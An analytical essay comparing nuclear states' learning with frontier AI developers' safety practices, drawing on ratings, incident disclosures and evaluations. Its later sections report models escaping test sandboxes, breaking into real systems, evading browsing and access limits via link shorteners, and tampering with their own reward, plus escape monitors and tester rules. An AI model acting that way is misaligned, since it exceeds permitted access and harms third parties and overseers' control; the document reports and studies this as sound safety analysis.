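For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials. Their answers suggest that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control escalation. Because they felt safe from nuclear war, they took larger conventional risks. This pattern, known as the stability–instability paradox, means that deterrence helps explain both the growing violence and its limits. However, the interviews took place after the crisis had ended well, so the interviewees may overrate how much control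 the two sides had.

The evidence for skill is mixed. In 2016 Pakistan's denial let both governments claim success, and in 2019 Pakistan used the pilot's return to present itself as responsible. Both sides had a similar opportunity on 7 May 2025, when India could claim to have punished terrorists and Pakistan could claim to have shot down Indian jets. But Pakistan chose to retaliate, and the exchange went on for three more days. Clary finds that each side sometimes surprised the other and probably saw some of the other's replies as escalation when they were meant to be proportionate.

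The most worrying example came on 10 May, when India hit Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, just over a mile from the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the strike had left Pakistan no option but to retaliate. In the same report, carried by BusinessWorld, Clary said that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended. He warned both countries not to conclude that they can fight without risking nuclear war.

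American mediation clearly mattered in 2019, and probably in 2025. On 8 May 2025 Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "none of our business". Within a day, after reports that Pakistan's nuclear authority would meet, he phoned Modi. India says that the two armies arranged the ceasefire themselves over their military hotline. That could be true even if American mediation mattered, since American pressure may have persuaded them to use the hotline. But to the extent that restraint depends on Washington, India and Pakistan have not learned it, and it could fail if a future American government decides to stay out. The raid of 2016 ended without outside help, but it was by far the smallest of the three clashes.

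Luck also played a part. Narang and Sagan list several ways the 2019 crisis could have grown: the captured pilot might have died, Pakistan's bombs might have hit civilians, India might have fired its missiles, or India's nuclear-armed submarine might have had an accident. A serious accident did happen on the morning of the air battle, when Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground. India's stray missile of 2022 did no harm in a calm month, but had it been launched on 9 May 2025, Pakistan could easily have misread it.

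The absence of nuclear use in six crises is only limited evidence that the risk was low. Suppose each crisis carried the same independent chance of nuclear use. Even if that chance had been 39 percent, all six would have ended without a nuclear explosion about one time in twenty, because 0.61 to the sixth power is roughly 0.05. The real risk was surely much lower, but the record alone cannot show whether it was one in ten or one in ten thousand, or that it is falling.

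India and China provide a better example of restraint. In 2020 more than twenty soldiers died in a clash on their disputed Himalayan border. According to Clary, neither side used firearms, and most of the dead were killed by blows, falls or cold. The two countries had agreed in 1996 not to shoot near the line, and both had reason to keep that rule even during the clash. Sood adds that neither government made nuclear threats. He attributes this partly to their similar nuclear doctrines and partly to the remoteness of the territory, which matters less to China than Taiwan does.

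### Whether older nuclear states keep what they learned

Russia had been a nuclear state for more than seventy years when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Three days later President Vladimir Putin publicly ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. That September he threatened to use all available means to defend Russian territory and said he was not bluffing. He was about to add four Ukrainian regions to that territory. In November 2024 Russia loosened its official conditions for nuclear use. Soviet leaders had mostly avoided such open threats after 1962. The main exception was the 1969 border crisis.

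Putin was ten years old during the Cuban missile crisis, so if caution comes from personal fear, as Cohen argues, one would not expect him to have it. Narang and Sagan add that he had surrounded himself with people who told him what he wanted to hear, and suspect this contributed to the invasion.

Washington and Moscow still observed the old rule against fighting each other directly. The United States ruled out fighting in Ukraine from the beginning, Russia avoided attacking NATO countries that supplied Ukraine with weapons, and the American and Russian armed forces opened a telephone line in March 2022 to prevent accidental clashes. However, Moscow abandoned much of its former restraint about nuclear threats. According to Sood, the threats did not deter Ukraine, which believed its existence was at stake. They may have slowed Western arms deliveries, and if so, Russia has learned that nuclear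 threats are useful.

Arms control has weakened too. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, which had been the clearest case of complex learning in the Cold War. In 2019 it left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range forces, allowed each 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

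Officials may still remember why they wanted limits. The United States now wants to deter China as well as Russia, so a treaty with Russia alone looks less attractive in Washington than it once did. But if a change in circumstances can undo a lesson within a few decades, a state's total years of experience are a poor guide to how it will behave.

China is the hardest case to judge. For decades it kept a small retaliatory force, close to what advocates of the hypothesis recommend. Sood puts its arsenal at about 500 warheads, expected to treble over the next decade, and describes new solid-fuelled missiles that China could launch quickly on warning of an attack. Bell and Miller attribute the expansion to American weapons that might destroy a small Chinese force before launch. If they are right, China still aims to survive a first strike and has changed only how it does so. It also still promises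 not to use nuclear weapons first. But keeping missiles ready to launch on warning creates a risk of launching them on a false warning, which China largely avoided while it stored its warheads separately from its missiles.

States can also lose practical knowledge. After the bomber crew flew six warheads across the United States by mistake in 2007, a Pentagon task force found that the Air Force's commitment to its nuclear mission had declined badly since the Cold War. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the government no longer knew how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it needed to refurbish submarine warheads. The workers who made Fogbank in the 1980s had kept few records, and almost all of those workers had since retired or left. When engineers rebuilt the process, the new material did not work properly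 until they restored an impurity that the original workers had not known was essential.

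## New frontier AI developers and the safety practices of older ones, 2021–2026

Frontier AI developers are companies that build some of the most capable general-purpose models of their time. As with nuclear states, a few have worked with the technology for years and new ones keep arriving. If the nuclear learning hypothesis applied to these companies, experience would have made the older ones more careful. New companies would be the most dangerous unless they could learn from the others' mistakes.

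### Nye's comparison with cyber security

Joseph Nye had already tried to apply nuclear lessons to a newer technology in a 2011 article on cyber security. He accepted that the differences are large. A nuclear explosion is obvious, while hostile code can sit unnoticed in a network for a long time. Cyber attacks can do harm on a small scale, and private companies own most of the internet. He still thought that nuclear history could show how institutions learn to deal with a technology they barely understand. He wrote that the study of cyber conflict was chronologically at the equivalent of 1960 in the nuclear era, but its ideas were closer to those of 1950.

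Several of Nye's points also apply to AI. Early strategies go out of date. For example, some nuclear plans assumed atomic bombs were scarce, and the hydrogen bomb made those plans obsolete. Experts also have to reason about events nobody has seen. Nye quotes Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon analyst of the early 1960s, who told a general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. Regulators can come to serve the industry they supervise. The congressional committee whose members found a lone sentry guarding nuclear weapons in Germany later became, in Nye's view, more interested in promoting nuclear power than in controlling it. Companies also have a financial reason to hide a security breach, because disclosure can damage public confidence and the share price.

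Nye told The CyberWire, a security news podcast, that states generally take about twenty years to adjust to a disruptive technology, basing this on the nuclear case. His hopes for cyber security have only partly come true. The United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

### Older and newer developers

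The first table gives the main dates for eight developers. Deciding which model was a company's first near the frontier takes some judgement, as does choosing a starting date for India or Pakistan. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards. The release dates for the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, come from Lambert's (2026) timeline in *Open Language Models*. The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

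| Developer | Founded | First model near the frontier | First safety framework | Grade, July 2026 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Gopher, December 2021 | May 2024 | C (C) |
| Meta | AI laboratory since 2013 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | February 2025 | D+ (D) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | GPT-3, mid-2020 | December 2023 | C (C+) |
| Z.ai | 2019 | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | None by June 2026 | D- (D) |
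| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | September 2023 | C+ (C+) |
| xAI | 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | F (D) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | V3, December 2024 | None by June 2026 | F (D) |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Not covered by the index | Not graded |

Older companies generally get better grades. The three that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, were all founded in 2023, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind are near the top. But Anthropic has the highest grade despite being younger than Z.ai, and Meta has a lower grade than OpenAI even though Meta's AI laboratory is older.

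The index also favors companies that disclose more. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. A careful company could still score badly if it is secretive. Outsiders similarly know little about how Israel guards its nuclear weapons. The institute is also an advocate, with a mission to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

Comparing the companies at the same age makes the newcomers look less unusual, but it is too favorable to them, because nobody had written a safety framework in 2020 and by 2025 a new company could copy several. OpenAI took about three and a half years after GPT-3 to publish one. When the institute stopped collecting evidence, DeepSeek had gone about 17 months without one and Z.ai about 10. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised to publish one when it signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

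Frameworks are only promises, so the second table covers reporting, outside testing and incident handling. The third column gives the institute's letter grade for risk assessment as a whole, including a company's own tests.

| Developer | Safety reports | Outside testing | Example of a response to an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | With most major models since March 2023 | Several outside groups (C+) | Disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test |
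| Google DeepMind | With major models, sometimes late | Some outside groups (C+) | Paused Gemini's pictures of people in 2024 after historical errors |
| Anthropic | With major models since July 2023, plus regular risk reports | The evaluator METR and the UK AI Security Institute, among others (C+) | Searched its past tests and cut internet access in 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4's came about six weeks after its launch in 2025 | Little published (D-) | Published its chatbot's instructions in 2025 |
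| DeepSeek | Safety tests in a 2025 journal article | An American government centre, on its own initiative (F) | Closed an exposed database in 2025 |
| Z.ai | Limited, though more than its Chinese peers | Little published (F) | Has some arrangements for handling incidents |

### Whether the older companies grew more careful

The gap between old and new companies may have causes other than experience. The hypothesis is about change within the same state or company, and the evidence on that is mixed at best. Of the eight companies graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta received a higher grade the second time, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. OpenAI's drop may mean little, since its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The institute had also added two indicators, on major incidents and on military use, which could have lowered some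 grades even if the companies' conduct had not changed.

The weakening of companies' safety pledges is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make restraint depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the institute's index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

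The same older developers have learned a good deal about the risks since 2023. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, and Anthropic has committed to outside audits. However, these companies now promise less about stopping than they did in 2023.

One could call the retreat from pause pledges a lesson of experience, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Bell and Miller made the same point about nuclear states, arguing that India came to see its restraint as a weakness that Pakistan could exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would support a slowdown or pause if all the leading companies, including those in China, did so together under terms that others could verify. This view may be sensible, but it also allows every company to keep going until somebody else arranges the agreement.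 The institute notes that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

### Law, money and country

Published frameworks have improved recently partly because of law. The institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. But the first frameworks, from 2023 and 2024, came before any such requirement, so law cannot explain them.

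Governments have also held back particular models. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model on national security grounds. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, OpenAI then limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. It released the model to the public on 9 July. Someone who looked only at the release dates might mistake the government's caution for the companies' own.

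A company's grade depends only partly on its country. American companies range from C+ to F, and the three failing grades went to one American, one Chinese and one European company. The European company, Mistral, came last although the European Union regulates AI more heavily than most governments. Country seems more important in China, where no graded company did better than D-. The reviewers thought that the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own decisions.

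Lack of money is a poor explanation too. Meta and xAI have had billions of dollars to spend, and Anthropic started with far less than Google. Smaller companies such as DeepSeek may lack staff for elaborate tests, but writing and publishing a framework costs little compared with training a model. Competition for revenue probably matters more than the size of a company's budget, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers.

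### Practices that people carry with them

Anthropic is the best evidence that a new developer can start out careful. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and several of them, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worked on GPT-3. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, and it published a safety framework three months before OpenAI did. Salik's model of how firms learn, which comes from business research, includes hiring people who already have the knowledge. Anthropic went further, because its founders already had the knowledge when they started the company.

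Some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with it about safety, so Anthropic attracted people who already cared about safety. Its early caution may therefore owe more to selection than to anything its founders had learned at OpenAI.

xAI shows that experienced staff are not enough. Elon Musk, who founded it in 2023, had been a co-founder of OpenAI, and his first technical team came largely from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other established laboratories. They knew how to build a frontier model and did so quickly. They must also have known about the safety practices of their former employers, yet in 2026 the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. People can carry methods into a new company, but its leaders decide which ones to use.

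In February 2025 users discovered that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's co-founders blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The response fits Sagan's account of organizations, because blaming one person lets an organization avoid asking why its procedures allowed the change.

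### Tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment for risky tests, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After this disclosure, Anthropic, an older developer and a rival of OpenAI, reviewed its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

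The models had been doing "capture the flag" exercises, which involve retrieving protected data from a simulated network. An outside partner, Irregular, ran the exercises, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they had no internet access. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar problem in tests where it had deliberately given a model internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests.

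Anthropic paused its cyber tests, then restarted them with new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment itself. It built a program that watches for attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Nye had expected something like this in cyber security, where a defender may have 300 milliseconds to respond and people must therefore delegate the decision in advance. Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

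- run cyber tests in an isolated environment with no internet access by default
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins
- check that the exercise can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task may look for a way around it
- tell the model exactly which targets and actions are allowed
- monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes outside those limits

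Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, that the company's first review had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risks of misaligned models, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). As with the congressional tour that led to locks on nuclear weapons, preparing for outsiders exposed a problem that insiders had overlooked. But METR looked at these records by agreement, whereas the congressional committee had a legal right to inspect.

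In October Anthropic disclosed a different set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, gotten around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, so Anthropic briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact as minimal.

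*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic then cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This was a stricter version of the rule it had adopted for cyber tests in August. Each fix seems to have covered the area where the last problem appeared. In the spring the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but by its own account it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The American military made the same kind of mistake after the false alarm of 1979. It moved its test tapes to a separate site, then had more false alarms in 1980 because of faulty chips.

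Cutting the connection is simple learning, because it contains the behaviour without removing its cause. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still attacked the systems when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The company blames motivated reasoning and recklessness, both of which it had described in earlier reports on its models but had not eliminated.

Anthropic has also investigated what caused the incidents, using a method similar to Sandia's burning of circuit boards. Its researchers suspected that models learn to misbehave from flawed training tasks that let them earn a reward by cheating, so they deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The experiment makes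 the explanation plausible but does not prove that cheating in training caused the real incidents, and Anthropic does not claim that it was the only cause.

Some of this work came before the public incidents. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. A developer can learn from warning signs inside the company, as Congress saw the need for locks on nuclear weapons before anyone had misused one.

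### Grok's repeated failures

The best-documented incidents at a newer developer involve Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorization. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

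Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologized and blamed a software update that had made the chatbot echo extremist posts by users. The update stayed live for 16 hours, despite the promised monitoring. The May reforms didn't prevent this failure, but they made it easier to explain, because outsiders could read Grok's published instructions and see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

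Around the turn of 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. xAI first limited the feature on X to paying customers. It announced tighter restrictions on editing pictures of real people only after Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. The regulator's pressure probably influenced that decision more than anything xAI had learned from the year before.

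xAI, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes is now called SpaceXAI, had little experience in these years, so its record might seem to fit the hypothesis. Musk's aims are at least as good an explanation. He wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals, and several of the failures followed from that choice. A more experienced company with the same aim might have avoided the 16-hour delay but would still have run into trouble. Among the smaller nuclear states, too, aims seemed to explain conduct better than experience did.

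Anthropic and xAI both started by fixing the fault that had just become public. Anthropic then looked for others and published what it found, even when the results were embarrassing, while xAI's public statements mostly explained one fault at a time. xAI could not have hidden the harm Grok did, because its posts and images offended or injured people directly and in public, whereas outsiders might not have noticed Anthropic's break-ins for a long time.

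### Months instead of years

New AI developers follow the leaders much more closely than new nuclear states did. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on a broad capability index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score.

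| Follower | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain, 1952 | 7 years |
| France, 1960 | 15 years |
| China, 1964 | 19 years |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days |

Even the shortest nuclear gap was about 16 times as long as Kimi's. Other measures give somewhat longer AI gaps, but none close to four years. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. For cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones, which suggests that public scores understate the gap. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with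 unreleased models.

The nuclear and AI halves of the table measure slightly different things. A first nuclear test is a fixed threshold that a state has to cross only once. The AI frontier keeps moving, so a company that is three months behind today may still be three months behind next year. For learning, the important measure is how long the leaders have to find out how a given capability goes wrong before other companies have it too.

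The leading developers' head start may be too short. Anthropic took about seven months, from January to August 2026, to discover the break-in by its early version of Opus 4.6. That is longer than Epoch AI's average gap and at least as long as the gap in cyber skills. By then, other developers had probably released models of similar ability that anyone could download.

Lessons learned late are also harder to apply. The United States could fit locks to weapons already in Europe because it still had custody of them. Moonshot AI can improve its next model, but it can't recall copies of Kimi that users have already downloaded.

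AI developers gain experience much faster than nuclear weapons programs did. The thirty or so American nuclear accidents were too few to prove that the bombs were safe, and no laboratory could have repeated real accidents often enough to find out. An AI developer can repeat a test thousands of times in a day. About three million runs without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was below one in a million, the figure in Walske's accident standard. But the result would hold only for that model under the conditions tested, and the company may replace the model within months.

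### Which nuclear mechanisms carry over

Fear is the part of the nuclear learning hypothesis that applies least well to AI developers. No known AI incident has given a chief executive the kind of scare that Michael Cohen thinks makes leaders cautious. Anthropic's break-ins alarmed specialists, but they harmed a handful of organizations and ended before most people heard about them. Managers may fear a lawsuit or a government order more than the technology itself. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to minors. Such suits could make companies more careful about harms that courts recognize, though not necessarily about larger ones that have not happened yet.

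AI developers can adopt each other's published safety methods much more easily than nuclear states could. Pakistan did not trust American locks, but a developer can read Anthropic's rules for testers, or the transcript it released of one incident, without asking anyone or trusting any equipment. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing details of the Hugging Face incident and used them in its own simulations. But Nye pointed out that competition law limits how far private companies can cooperate, which may be why Anthropic calls for a "lawful" way to coordinate the pace of development. A published account of how a model escaped from its sandbox could also help someone who wanted to repeat the escape.

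Companies also keep secrets, for commercial as well as security reasons. Nye's point about hidden breaches applies to them, since a developer that reports an incident invites bad publicity and investigations that a rival can avoid by staying quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents anyway. It is hard to say whether newer developers had similar incidents in 2026, because a company that never checks its test records has nothing to disclose. Feaver and Sagan faced the same difficulty with the safety records of closed governments.

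Competition affects companies faster than it affects states. Bell and Miller thought nuclear states learn little from it, but a company can fail, and a serious accident could ruin it. In principle, that should make developers more careful than governments. But a company can also fail by being slow, and it faces that risk every few months, while a ruinous accident may never happen. With open-weight models a few months behind, a developer that delayed each release by a quarter for further testing could lose most of its lead.

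A developer can easily draw the wrong lessons from incidents that do little harm. It can take comfort from the minimal impact of its model's mistakes, much as an officer could after Goldsboro. Anthropic stresses that its models stayed within a narrow task, did not coordinate with other copies and did not hide what they had done. These are fair points about how serious the incidents were, but they describe this generation of models, and a later one might fail differently. A developer might also wrongly treat the incidents as a problem only with test environments, even though customers use similar models on the real internet every day.

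### Whether a small incident could teach the industry

The best reason for optimism is how quickly organizations changed their behaviour in response to news of the July 2026 incidents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records within weeks. Anthropic's findings led to new rules for its outside testers, and the UK AI Security Institute changed its practice. These changes happened without a catastrophe, and most of the organizations that made them had not caused the incident that prompted the search. Nuclear states rarely learned from each other this fast. France, for example, had been a nuclear state for more than ten years before it began to receive American advice.

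Small incidents are also common enough to study. Airlines learn from minor faults because they see many of them and have rules for reporting them, and AI developers could do the same. The American government seems to want this. Hashim and Irwin report that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, assigned the official Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Compulsory reporting would reduce the advantage a company gains by staying silent.

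One argument against the hypothesis is that the organizations that learned from these events, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute, were already among those most concerned with safety. Whether DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or xAI searched their records after reading about the same events matters more to the hypothesis, and there is no good public evidence that they did. xAI had three public failures of its own between May 2025 and January 2026 and still received a lower grade in July 2026 than in the previous edition. Incidents elsewhere are unlikely to change a company much if its own incidents do not.

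The organizations also learned narrow lessons. They have better sandboxes and closer monitoring, but the incidents have not led any leading developer to restore a pledge to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's leaders responded by calling for coordination across the industry, which depends on others. This resembles the superpowers' record after 1962, when they agreed on a hotline within a year but took ten years to limit their missiles, a period that would cover many generations of AI models.

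A small incident therefore seems likely to improve how careful developers run their tests, as long as they disclose it in enough detail for others to copy the remedy. It seems much less likely to change how fast the industry moves or to influence companies that do not want to learn from it. A larger accident might do both, but the people involved could misread it as badly as Khrushchev misread Suez.
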